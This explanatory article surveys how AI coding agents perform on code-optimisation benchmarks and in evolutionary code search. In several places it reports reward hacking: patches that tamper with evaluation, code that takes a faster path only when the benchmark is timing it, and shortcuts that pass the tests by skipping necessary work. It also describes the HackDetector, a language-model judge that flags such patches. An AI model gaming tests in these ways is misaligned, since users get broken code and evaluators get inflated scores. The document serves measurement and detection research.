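The flag `-O3` tells the compiler to optimise aggressively, and `-mavx2` allows it to use instructions that process more data at once. Flags made a large difference in Schardl's matrix example, where the compiler's optimisations had been off to begin with. Pillow's build already has them on by default, so turning them on again achieves little. The expert wrote the vector instructions by hand, with one loop that blends eight pixels at a time, another that blends four, and a plain loop for the rest.

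The expert patch still does the same arithmetic on every pixel and gets its speed from the processor, so by the definition used here it is also a shallow optimisation, although a difficult and valuable one. An optimisation can be shallow without being lazy, because "lazy" describes how little effort went into an edit, not whether the edit changed the method.

### Wrappers around compiled code

When Python loads a package, it first runs a file called `__init__.py`. An agent that doesn't want to touch the compiled core can use this file to replace a library function with its own Python version. Shetty and colleagues saw o4-mini do this repeatedly. On a task about `np.char.replace`, which replaces text in every string of an array, it added a wrapper that looks like this in shortened form:

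```
def replace(a, old, new, count=None):
    arr = np.asarray(a)
    if arr.dtype.kind == 'U' and arr.ndim == 1 and count is None:
        joined = '\0'.join(arr.tolist())
        parts = joined.replace(old, new).split('\0')
        return np.array(parts, dtype=arr.dtype)
    return original_replace(a, old, new, count)
```

The wrapper joins all the strings into one, makes the replacement once, and splits the result again. The idea is reasonable because one call replaces thousands. But NumPy gives every string in an array the same fixed width, and the wrapper reuses the old width for the new strings. In an array containing "cat" and "dog", each string has room for three characters, so replacing "cat" with "horse" produces "hor". The hidden tests caught this error. The expert's C++ version calculates how much space the new strings need before writing them.

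A pandas patch by the same model shows that an agent may not check whether its change makes the code faster. Asked to speed up date formatting, o4-mini wrote a special case for monthly periods in the default format. Shetty and colleagues measured no speedup and blamed the narrowness of the special case. A simpler explanation may be that the new code never runs, because the printed patch places it in the middle of the package's list of features, which is descriptive text that Python stores but doesn't execute. Timing the test before and after the edit would have revealed the problem.

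### Fast paths for the tested input

NumPy's `ljust` pads strings to a given width. It accepts either one width for the whole array or a separate width for each string, and the same goes for the padding character. The fast path that o4-mini added applies only under this condition:

```
if a_arr.shape == width_arr.shape == fill_arr.shape:
    # pad the strings one at a time in Python
```

An ordinary call, such as one that pads 8,000 words to 20 characters with spaces, passes a single width and a single padding character. The shapes don't match, so the call runs the old code and is no faster. The expert moved the padding functions into C++, which speeds up both kinds of call.

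### Short attempts and supplied plans

Shetty and colleagues found lazy optimisation in nearly 30% of o4-mini's trajectories, the records of everything an agent does during an attempt. This figure is rough because o4-mini itself classified the trajectories, using categories the researchers had written. They also found that in more than 60% of the unsuccessful attempts, the agent edited at most 15% as many lines as the expert. Line count alone is a poor measure of depth, because a short patch can still be good and some expert commits include formatting and other unrelated changes.

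The agents also tended to stop early, with 75% of trajectories ending before step 100 even when the budget was 200 steps or more. Several short attempts worked better than one long one. With eight attempts of 50 steps each, o4-mini solved 8.8% of the tasks at least once, compared with 2.0% for a single attempt of up to 400 steps. A programmer given eight patches wouldn't benefit quite as much, because identifying a successful one required the benchmark's hidden tests.

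Shetty and colleagues tested whether the agents took shortcuts because they couldn't think of anything better. They had o4-mini turn each expert patch into a detailed written plan of up to ten points, then gave the plan to o4-mini working as an agent. One plan, for a function that multiplies vectors, lists eight files to edit and describes what to change in each. Even with a plan, the agent succeeded on only 5.7% of first attempts.

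So a shortage of ideas was not the main obstacle, at least for this model. Writing low-level code that works was also hard. Given ten attempts at each task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the tasks where the expert had edited only Python and 4.0% of the rest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited C more readily, and on another Pillow-SIMD task it tried the same kind of solution as the expert, using vector instructions that process eight pixels at once. The program crashed on an invalid memory read. For an agent that can't write such code safely, a Python wrapper may be the best edit available.

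### A better method than the expert's

In one task, o4-mini found a better method than the developer had. A TIFF image file can contain several frames, and Pillow's `n_frames` property returns the number. The old code counted the frames by moving through them one at a time and processing each. Shetty and colleagues give the complexity of this as O(*n*²) for *n* frames.

Counting frames doesn't require their contents. Each frame has a directory, which begins with a two-byte count of its entries. Each entry takes 12 bytes, and after the last one comes the position of the next frame's directory. The new code follows these positions, as this shortened version shows:

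```
while offset:
    count += 1
    fp.seek(offset)
    num_entries = read_two_bytes(fp)
    fp.seek(offset + 2 + num_entries * 12)
    offset = read_four_bytes(fp)
```

o4-mini's version reads six bytes per frame and skips everything else, so the work is O(*n*). The human developer had only added a simple check. Shetty and colleagues report a speedup of about 4.2x for o4-mini's version on files with several frames. The test files have at most five frames, which limits the benefit of the better growth rate, and files with hundreds of frames should gain more. The change is a substantive improvement in about twenty lines, though the same model elsewhere put code inside a block of descriptive text.

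Other successes were shallower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed a pandas task about looking up rows by exact key, partly by storing each result for reuse. The test ran ten iterations of lookups. If the iterations repeat the same keys, nine of every ten lookups come from the cache, and much of the speedup comes from the test's repetition. The expert sped up every kind of lookup. On a task from the web server Tornado, o4-mini added a fast path for writing data when a connection is idle, while the expert redesigned how the program buffers data. Both models' patches counted as successes because each matched the expert's speed on the tests.

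### The HackDetector

By late 2025, newer models were passing more tasks with patches of this sort and with worse ones, some of which tampered with the evaluation. In November, *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) introduced the HackDetector, which uses a language model to judge each patch.

For each patch, the system gathers the relevant tests, the expert patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric for distinguishing real improvement from gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 uses this material to judge whether the agent's patch is a reward hack, and gives its reasons. The system repeats this several times independently and takes a majority vote. The confidence score is the share of verdicts in the majority, so a three-to-two vote gives 60%. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand to tune the system and its rubric.

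Voting reduces a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. As with the scaffolds, if the judge is usually wrong about some kind of patch, a majority vote makes it wrong more often. The human checks are therefore at least as important as the repeated verdicts. They covered patches that the detector had flagged, so they are good for finding false alarms but not missed hacks.

Shetty and Jain report a figure of 30% for two different measures. On average across models, the detector classified 30% of all attempts as hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, and hacks that passed made up 18% of attempts. For the worst models, such as OpenAI's o3, hacks that passed the tests reached 30% of attempts.

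Most of these hacks didn't score, because they didn't reach 95% of the expert's speedup. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that met this threshold. But few models were solving more than 15% of the tasks at the time, so these hacks could make up a large part of a model's score. When Shetty and Jain adjusted the leaderboard for hacks, o3 dropped from second place to sixth and the open-weight model Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

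### A lookup table for np.exp

One of the flagged patches is partly a good idea. The task was to speed up `np.exp`, NumPy's exponential function, for half-precision numbers. These take up 16 bits each, so there are only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values. GPT-5's patch computes the exponential of every value, stores the results in a table and then looks up the answers. For an array of a million numbers, it calculates 65,536 exponentials instead of a million. The digit-sum table in Woolf's puzzle worked the same way, and that was a real improvement in method.

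GPT-5 installed the table by replacing `np.exp` with an ordinary Python function that uses the table for half-precision numbers with default options and sends everything else to the original. Calls with any other type of number become slightly slower because they now go through extra Python code. The replacement also lacks the methods of NumPy's own mathematical functions, so a program that uses `np.exp.at` to update selected elements of an array would stop working. The expert instead added half-precision routines to the compiled core and let NumPy choose the right one for the processor.

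The verdict is fair for the patch as a whole, but the table could have been a reasonable submission if GPT-5 had put it inside the existing function. Even then, it would suit large arrays better than small ones, because a program that needs only ten exponentials would have to wait for all 65,536 to be computed.

### A contiguity check that looks at three numbers

Hugging Face's Datasets library lets users select rows by number. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take one slice of the data, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. It has to check first that they really are consecutive. The expert patch goes through the whole list once and compares each number with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a check that is essentially this:

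```
def is_contiguous(rows):
    first, last = rows[0], rows[-1]
    if last != first + len(rows) - 1:
        return False
    middle = len(rows) // 2
    return rows[middle] == first + middle
```

For the list [0, 1, 2, 7, 4], the first, middle and last numbers are 0, 2 and 4, as they would be in five consecutive numbers starting at 0. The function therefore returns true, and the library returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The user asked for row 7 but gets row 3, with no error message.

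On paper the patch reduces the cost of the check from O(*n*) to O(1), which would normally be a strong sign of a better method. But no correct check can skip part of an arbitrary list, since the number it skips could be the one out of place. The lower growth rate comes from leaving out necessary work. (If the library knew that the numbers were in increasing order without repeats, comparing the first and last would be enough, and the middle one would add nothing.)

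The benchmark's tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists. A random selection from 1,000 rows satisfies both conditions about once in a million tries, so the tests had almost no chance of exposing the error. Real users are more likely to trigger it. For example, if someone takes rows 0 to 9,999 and swaps two of them at random, they will get the rows back in their original order more than 99.9% of the time.

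### A deleted feature in Pydantic

Pydantic is a library that checks whether data has the right types. It lets programmers define a general model and then create specific versions, such as `MyModel[int]` for whole numbers. Python's pickle module, which saves objects so that a program can load them later, finds each class by looking up its name in the module that defined it. Pydantic therefore has to register every new version in the right module. It examined the whole stack of active function calls to find that module.

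The developer fixed this bottleneck with a small edit that looks directly at the one place in the stack that matters, which gives the same result with less work. Gemini removed the registration altogether. Creating a model became very fast, but saving a `MyModel[int]` object with pickle now fails with an error. The tests passed because they didn't save any objects.

The contiguity check and the Pydantic patch are easier to judge than the table. Both are faster because they skip part of the job, and any user who needs that part gets a wrong answer or an error. A single extra test would have caught either one, but someone would have had to anticipate the failure to write it.

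### Scores since the first results

In the original paper of May 2025, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of first attempts, and GPT-4o solved nothing. In December 2025 the GSO team announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, with Gemini 3 Pro in second place. The team found that the newer models explored more, started making changes earlier, and analysed algorithmic complexity more before choosing an approach.

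Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which draws on the benchmark's official reports, lists Claude Opus 4.7 first (44.1%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort (42.4%) and GPT-5.5 (40.2%). Opus 4.5 scores 27.8%. These scores appear to be unadjusted, because o3 ranks second among the models available when the HackDetector came out, as it did before the adjustment. Small differences between scores mean little, because some of the percentages can't come from all 102 tasks and must leave some tasks out.

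The official GSO leaderboard now has a hack-adjusted column beside the raw score. Deng and colleagues calculated both scores for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, using a hack detector that combines GSO's with one from SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark. They ran both models in OpenHands, GSO's usual scaffold, and in PerfAgent, their own scaffold. They also ran GPT-5.1 in a simpler loop that only gave the model the measured time after each patch and prompted it for another.

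| Model and scaffold | Raw score (%) | Hack-adjusted (%) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 20.6 | 19.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, timing loop | 33.3 | 29.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 44.1 | 39.2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2, OpenHands | 9.8 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Kimi K2, PerfAgent | 10.8 | 5.9 | 5 |

Six of Kimi K2's ten successes in OpenHands were hacks, so its raw score is a very poor measure of its ability to optimise code. GPT-5.1 lost only one success to hacks in OpenHands but four or five in the two loops, where it kept working to lower a measured time. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that more pressure to improve the metric produces more hacks. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand and warn that a model judge can still miss subtle exploits or flag legitimate fast paths.

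Even after the adjustment, PerfAgent doubled GPT-5.1's score. It runs a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, and gives the agent a summary that includes the compiled code. When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent rebuilds the library, tests and profiles it again, and prompts the agent to improve it further. The agent can submit up to five patches, and PerfAgent keeps the fastest correct one. The extra submissions don't explain the whole gain. Deng and colleagues also ran OpenHands five times on each task and used the hidden tests to choose the best result, which gave 26.5% at $11.01 per task. PerfAgent scored 39.2% at $2.88 per task.

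One of PerfAgent's successes was `np.char.replace`, the task on which o4-mini's wrapper had cut strings short. GPT-5.1 also began with shortcuts. Its first patch added a fast path for simple arguments and gave a 1.40x speedup, and its second added another fast path in Python and raised that to 2.36x. The profiler still showed that the program spent much of its time creating a separate Python object for every string. On its third attempt, GPT-5.1 wrote a dedicated C routine that avoids this, which raised the speedup to 5.56x. Its fourth patch stopped measuring each string's length repeatedly and reached 5.87x.

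The final patch takes the same approach as the expert's, which has been public on GitHub, so GPT-5.1 may have seen it in training. In 2025 Shetty and colleagues could cite low scores as a sign that models weren't reproducing remembered patches, but that argument no longer works now that scores are above 40%. Still, memory alone is unlikely to explain this patch, since GPT-5.1 wrote the C routine only after two shallower patches and two more profiler reports.

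## The SWE-fficiency benchmark: stopping early and speeding up the wrong function

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 498 tasks that involve speeding up nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas, SciPy and Matplotlib. Like GSO, it compares each patch with the one a developer wrote for the same problem. Ma and colleagues also studied which functions the models sped up, how long they kept working and what kinds of edits they made. Their results help explain how a model can make a program faster and still miss most of the available gain.

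### From pull requests to tasks

Ma and colleagues began with 96,457 merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the projects accepted. They kept those that mentioned performance and did not change the tests, since new tests usually mean new behaviour. Of these, 1,041 changed code that the team could build and that the project's existing tests covered. For each one, they hand-wrote a workload, a short script that runs and times the slow operation. In 498 cases, the expert patch made the workload clearly faster.

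The agent gets the library's code, the workload, three hours and up to 100 actions, such as editing a file or running a command. It has to find out why the workload is slow and which tests its change might break. Scoring uses the same workload the agent sees, whereas GSO keeps most of its performance tests hidden. An edit that speeds up only this workload can therefore score well.

### What the speedup ratio hides

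The score for a task is the speedup ratio, the model's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert makes a workload 5x faster and the model makes it 1.2x faster, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no change, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the 498 ratios.

GPT-5 scored highest of the eleven models in the paper, at 0.150x. The score is the harmonic mean, across tasks, of the expert's running time divided by the model's, so the workloads took on average 6.7 times as long with GPT-5's patch as with the expert's. However, 46% of GPT-5's patches were faster than the expert's, so the score doesn't mean that it usually achieved 15% of the expert's speedup. A few very slow results can dominate a harmonic mean. For example, nine ties with the expert and one ratio of 0.01 give 10 / (9 + 100), or 0.092.

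GPT-5's 498 relative times add up to 498 / 0.150, or 3,320. The 228 tasks where it beat the expert contribute less than 228 of that, so over 90% of the total comes from the other 270. A model that failed only the task with the largest expert speedup, about 249,000x, could score at most 0.002 on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Speedup ratio | Failed tests (%) | Slower than before (%) | Faster, but behind the expert (%) | Faster than the expert (%) |
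|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 18 | 4 | 32 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.098 | 15 | 4 | 43 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.047 | 35 | 12 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.041 | 19 | 5 | 44 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.007 | 40 | 18 | 34 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the tests about half as often as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat the expert more often, yet it scored slightly lower. It must have fallen further behind on a few tasks where the expert's gain was very large.

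The share of patches that beat the expert has the opposite weakness, because a 1% win counts as much as a tenfold one. Ma and colleagues prefer the ratio because it can still show progress after models catch up with experts. They found that models matched experts more closely on tasks with short workloads, small expert patches and modest expert speedups, and fell behind on the larger ones.

### Speeding up the wrong function

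Ma and colleagues profiled the original code, the expert's version and the model's version to find out where the gains came from. They worked out how much time the expert had saved in each function, then calculated what share of that saving was in functions the model had also sped up. The highest share in five sets of runs was 31%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so more than 68% of the expert's gain was in functions the model hadn't improved. The other four shares were between 25% and 30%. The analysis covered only patches that passed the tests and made the workload faster, and it didn't include GPT-5.

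By Amdahl's law, even a clever edit speeds up a program little if the function it changes takes up little of the running time. But the 68% is probably too high, because a function's time includes the time of every function it calls. Suppose the expert saves one second in a function whose caller is in the same file. The formula in the paper's appendix counts that second twice for the expert, once for each function, but only once for the model. A model that submitted the expert's own patch would then appear to have missed half the gain. The figures for whole files don't have this problem, and they show that 37% to 48% of the expert's gain was in files where the model had saved no time.

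Choosing a different function from the expert isn't always a mistake. A model can sometimes reach the same speed another way, such as by changing a different file so that it no longer calls the slow function. In a later blog post, also titled *SWE-fficiency*, Ma and Reddi (2026) give a figure of about 71%, which is an average share of the expert's gain. It doesn't measure how often models choose the wrong file or function, although the post describes it that way.

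Another experiment suggests that the models had trouble identifying what makes code slow, even when given the solution. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert patches and asked it to write workloads that would exercise the changed code. In 47% of cases, the expert patch produced no significant speedup on the model's workload.

### Stopping early

When a model fell short of the expert, it typically stopped after 30 to 50 of its 100 actions. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, which means settling for the first result that seems good enough. The runs that beat the expert were even shorter, so a short run isn't necessarily a bad sign. The other runs are a problem because they stopped with many actions left and a lot still to gain.

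The instructions may be partly responsible for early stopping. They tell the agent to make the workload faster, to try something else if it hasn't improved, and to finish once it is satisfied. They don't include the expert's speedup. An agent that has doubled the speed has met the instructions, and it would have to investigate further to find out that 20x is possible. PerfAgent, a scaffold that profiles each patch and then prompts the model for another, did much better on GSO with the same model, which suggests that at least some early stopping is easy to correct.

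Models also differ in how long they persist. The Chinese AI company MiniMax had its M3 model and several others optimise a matrix multiplication routine for graphics processors. Most of the others stopped making progress within 30 submissions and quit. M3 continued for about 24 hours and found its best version on its 145th submission, 9.4 times as fast as its first. This is a company's account of its own model on a single task, but it shows that a model can still find improvements after a long stretch without progress.

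### Missing values in pandas

Ma and colleagues found that models tended to add caches, early exits and identity checks, which skip work when two variables refer to the same object. Experts more often reduced the cost of processing each element, for example by moving a loop into compiled code. The researchers base this finding on reading patches and don't report how many were of each kind.

One of their examples compares a pandas column in the Arrow format with a value. Arrow stores the values separately from the record of which ones are missing. The comparison gives true, false or missing for each row, and pandas then converts the result to its own BooleanArray type. The old code first converted the result to a NumPy array. NumPy's plain boolean arrays can't hold missing values, so if there were any, the conversion produced an array of Python objects, which is much slower to work with.

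The expert filled the gaps with False before converting and kept a separate record of where they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for columns with nothing missing and labelled the remaining code "Slow path". For columns with missing values, the two versions differ in one line:

```
# expert
values = pc.fill_null(result, False).to_numpy()
mask = result.is_null().to_numpy()

# model
values = result.to_numpy().astype(bool)
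mask = result.is_null().to_numpy()
```

The model's version still builds the slow array of objects before converting it to booleans. It achieved a 2.3x speedup, compared with 20.5x for the expert's version, so its speedup ratio was 0.113.

The 2.3x speedup almost certainly comes from the "slow path", not the fast path that Ma and colleagues credit. When nothing is missing, the two versions do nearly the same work, so they could differ this much only if the workload contains missing values, in which case the fast path never runs. The slow path at least avoids the general-purpose routine that the old code used to build the BooleanArray. Nearly nine-tenths of the model's remaining running time was avoidable, and a profiler would have shown where that time was spent.

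### A cache that beat the expert

Shortcuts sometimes win. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, the old code for rotating a shape built a 3 by 3 rotation matrix and multiplied it by the current matrix, which takes 27 multiplications. The expert calculated only the six entries that a rotation can change. This takes 12 multiplications and avoids the overhead of using NumPy on such small arrays, and it made the workload 1.9x faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored the last rotation matrix and reused it if the next angle was the same, which gave 2.4x. (It also created a dictionary called `_rotation_cache` and never used it.)

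The model's cache helps only when a program repeatedly rotates the same object by the same angle, as this workload evidently does. With a new angle each time, the model's version would be slightly slower than the original, while the expert's would still be faster. The benchmark counts the cache as a win over the expert, and other wins in the table may be like it. Ma and colleagues start a new process for each timing so that caches don't carry over between timings, but a cache that avoids repeated work within a single timing still counts.

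In early trials, some models even engaged in reward hacking. Their code checked which function had called it and took a faster path only when the benchmark was timing it. The benchmark now rejects any patch that adds such a check, but it allows fast paths that depend on the size or type of the input, since these are common in human patches too.

Experts also use identity checks and early exits. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2025), in an early version of another benchmark, *FormulaCode*, describe how the maintainers of the astronomy library Astropy made the creation of angle objects 2 to 5 times faster. The maintainers replaced the comparison `unit == u.hour` with the faster identity check `unit is u.hour`, and they skipped validation for inputs already known to be valid. Skipping validation altogether would have made creation 5 to 10 times faster, but they rejected this because it could have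 let errors through. Their shortcut is sound because they first established when validation was unnecessary.

### A clumsier edit that runs faster

The pandas method `Series.to_dict` turns a column into a Python dictionary. The old code took each pair of label and value, split it up and put it back together. The expert removed this pointless step, for a 1.38x speedup. In simplified form, the change is:

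```
- return dict((label, value) for label, value in self.items())
+ return dict(self.items())
```

GPT-5 mini got 1.98x with a longer edit. Apart from a branch that runs the old code if `_values` doesn't exist, it amounts to this:

```
try:
    column = self._values.tolist()
except Exception:
    column = [item for item in self._values]
return dict(zip(self.index, column))
```

Ma and colleagues fairly cite this edit as an example of code that is hard to maintain. It relies on an internal attribute, handles the unlikely case that the attribute is missing, and would hide any unexpected error in the conversion. But it also makes the kind of improvement they credit to experts. The `tolist` call converts all the values in compiled code instead of one by one in Python, and the edit drops the same step that the expert removed.

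As submitted, the model's patch runs in 30% less time than the expert's version, but the maintainers have to read and test its extra branches for as long as the function exists. They could reasonably prefer the expert's single line if few programs spend much time in `to_dict`. The speedup ratio doesn't include this maintenance work, and by that measure the model's patch is 1.43 times as good as the expert's.

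Speed and maintainability don't have to conflict here. A pandas Series has a public `tolist` method, so the whole edit could be `return dict(zip(self.index, self.tolist()))`. This would probably be about as fast as the model's version and nearly as short as the expert's, although it uses some extra memory for the list. A reviewer would need to look at both the timings and the code to keep the model's good idea without merging its clumsy code.

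### Later scores and other benchmarks

On the SWE-fficiency leaderboard, last updated in February 2026, the best models score below 0.23x. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists MiniMax's M3, released in June, at 34.8%, or about 0.35x. On average, workloads took 2.9 times as long with M3's patches as with the experts', compared with 6.7 times for GPT-5 the year before. But M3's score comes from MiniMax's own tests, which used a different scaffold, less computing power and a shorter time limit than the original paper did. Both figures predate the current generation of models.

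*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), originally called SWE-Pro, measures memory as well as running time on 102 tasks from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. It tests each patch on a range of inputs and counts a change only if it clearly exceeds the measurement noise. With GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash as agents, 84% to 94% of the patches passed the correctness tests, but only 15% to 18% of the tasks showed a measurable change in running time, compared with 93% for expert patches. Peak memory changed measurably on at most 2% of the tasks with the agents' patches, compared with 71% with the experts'.

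Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 made more than three-quarters of the SWE-fficiency workloads faster. In *SWE-Opt*, by contrast, most correct patches had no detectable effect, even though the task description names the function to speed up. One likely reason for the difference is that *SWE-Opt* agents don't see the performance tests, whereas SWE-fficiency gives agents a script they can time after every edit. *SWE-Opt* also gave agents half as many steps, and its stricter noise filter excludes very small gains.

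Some of the rare successes were large. On a task about rolling windows, which calculate something over each successive stretch of data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup grew with the size of the input and reached about 100x, while peak memory use fell about 16-fold. A speedup that grows with the input is a sign of a better method, and a benchmark with only one small input would have missed most of it.

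*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results closer to those of SWE-fficiency. It has 140 tasks and uses the projects' own unit tests to measure speed. Expert patches reduced running time by 10.85% on average, counting only the statistically significant part of each gain. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, reduced it by 2.26%. The experts' gains kept rising as the tests' running time increased, while the model's levelled off. He and colleagues didn't show the agent the tests, because it might have removed every feature the tests didn't use.

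Neither of these benchmarks sorts edits by type, so they confirm the gap between models and experts but not the preference for shortcuts. The full version of *FormulaCode* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of that preference. It measures each patch on an average of about 265 workloads, and the agents it tested handled trade-offs between workloads less well than experts did. Edits that suit only a narrow set of inputs would probably have this effect, although a change of method can also help some workloads at the expense of others.

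## Evolutionary code search: new structure or retuned constants

ShinkaEvolve designed some of the scaffolds described earlier through evolutionary code search, which rewrites and scores programs. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 along with a list of new mathematical records. You can't tell from a record alone whether the search found a better method or kept the old one and adjusted the numbers in it until the score rose.

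### The search loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how the system works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the model may edit, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns its score. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps, which look like this in simplified form:

```
parent, examples = database.pick()
prompt = describe(task, parent, examples)
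edit = model.write(prompt)
child = apply(edit, parent)
score = evaluator.run(child)
database.add(child, score)
```

The database tends to return high-scoring programs, but it also keeps some that differ from them so that the search doesn't converge on one idea too early. The prompt contains the program to be improved, its score and a few other programs for inspiration. The model usually outputs a patch to the existing code. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced most of the candidates and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones.

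DeepMind didn't release AlphaEvolve's code, and other developers soon wrote open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Lange and colleagues designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer evaluations. It rejects new programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and it learns during the run which language models tend to produce improvements.

In most of the mathematical problems, the evolved program searches for the answer instead of containing it. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with scoring one candidate answer, so it is more efficient to have the model write a program that tries millions of candidates by itself. These programs contain many constants, such as step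 sizes and numbers of restarts, and changing any of them can change the score.

### From hand-placed circles to a solver

A common test is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve then reached 2.63598 within 150 program evaluations.

Sharma, in *OpenEvolve*, shows how the code changed in one search on this problem. The starting program puts one circle in the middle and the others in two rings, the outer one so wide that most of its centres fall outside the square. By generation 10 the program still uses rings, but with finely tuned numbers such as a central radius of 0.1675. By generation 100 it lists the centres row by row. The final version stops placing circles by hand and calls SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing:

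```
def objective(x):
    return -sum(radii(x))

result = minimize(objective, start, method='SLSQP',
                  constraints=no_overlaps)
```

SLSQP is a standard routine for improving a total under constraints. Here it adjusts 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle). It must satisfy a constraint for each of the 325 pairs of circles and keep every circle inside the square.

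Most of the packing quality seems to come from the solver, SLSQP. ShinkaEvolve's program starts from a spiral layout and combines SLSQP with simulated annealing, a technique that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. A search in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) found a much simpler program, which starts from a plain grid and then calls SLSQP. That program matched the best-known packings of 26 and 32 circles, so the spiral and the annealing weren't necessary to reach them.

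General-purpose solvers can beat AlphaEvolve's results even without an evolved program. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, wrote several of AlphaEvolve's problems as lists of constraints and gave them to two unmodified solvers. For 32 circles, both solvers found a packing whose radii total 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Berthold works for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, but the other is open source.

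The records are now so close together that the evaluator's tolerance for overlap matters. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve allows no overlap, while ShinkaEvolve's evaluator tolerates errors of up to one ten-millionth and OpenEvolve's up to one millionth. Even the loosest of these adds only about 0.00003 to the sum of 26 radii, too little to explain the gap of about 0.00012 between AlphaEvolve's record and ShinkaEvolve's.

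Moving from hand-placed circles to a solver is a substantive improvement to the program by the definition used here, because the solver works for any number of circles rather than the single number that a list of coordinates covers. The change isn't a mathematical discovery, since anyone could have called the same solver.

### Nine kinds of edit

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 complete runs to see which edits the searches made and which helped. They used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five language models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python, and the other ten were C++ programming contests from ALE-Bench, where the highest score wins because finding a perfect answer is impractical. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced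 10,672 programs.

A language model then labelled every edit with one or more of nine types:

| Type of edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tuning | Only numbers or settings | A new cooling rate in simulated annealing |
| Local refinement | A detail inside a routine | A bonus added to a scoring rule |
| Architectural change | The approach in a core part | A formula instead of a trial of many sizes |
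| Composition | A new part joins the old ones | An extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | Same output at lower cost | A partial sort instead of a full one |
| Bug fix | An error | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | A part disappears | No final optimisation phase |
| Refactor | Only the arrangement of the code | A definition in a different place |
| External dependency | An outside library comes or goes | A switch to JAX, a numerical library |

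Constant tuning was the most common type of edit, but three rarer types were the most likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the types using odds ratios, which divide the odds that one type of edit raised the score by the odds for all other edits. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. If, say, 20% of other edits raised the score, the success rates for these three types would be about 47%, 29% and 28%.

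Constant tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among edits in general, about the same ratio as for external dependencies (1.34). It therefore accounts for many of the new best scores, partly because it was so common overall.

### What a library call adds

An external dependency usually means new API calls, in this case to a library. These changes helped most often. A program that calls a solver for the first time gains a method it didn't have, often one that specialists have spent decades improving. The circle-packing program changed in this way. Extra calls to a model were the shallow option for agent scaffolds, because a scaffold that calls the same model five times repeats the same work.

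The odds ratio is less reliable than it looks, because it rests on 104 edits, about 1% of the total, and the "external dependency" label also covers removing a library. To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The researcher and the model agreed completely on 74.5% of them, but external dependency was the one category where agreement failed. Two-thirds of all edits also had more than one label, so an edit that imported a library and replaced the core algorithm counted in favour of both changes.

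Some of the gains also come from repairing programs that didn't work. Pelleriti and colleagues' example of an external dependency is an edit that introduces JAX and raises the score by 0.991. The parent program contained only a placeholder comment in place of the code, so any working program would have raised the score. Their example of a refactor, which by definition leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, gained 9,248 points by moving a definition ahead of its first use. C++ requires that order, so the parent probably didn't compile. The partial sort gained about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ points, close to the largest number that fits in a 64-bit integer, which suggests that its parent had received an error value as a score.

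The researchers chose these examples for clarity, so they don't show how common such repairs are. But an odds ratio that counts every rise in score treats a repair as an improvement to a working program. Recalculating it only for parent programs that already worked would separate the two. Timing may also matter, because a program can gain a solver only once, probably when there is still a lot to improve, whereas constant tuning continues after most of the easy gains have been made.

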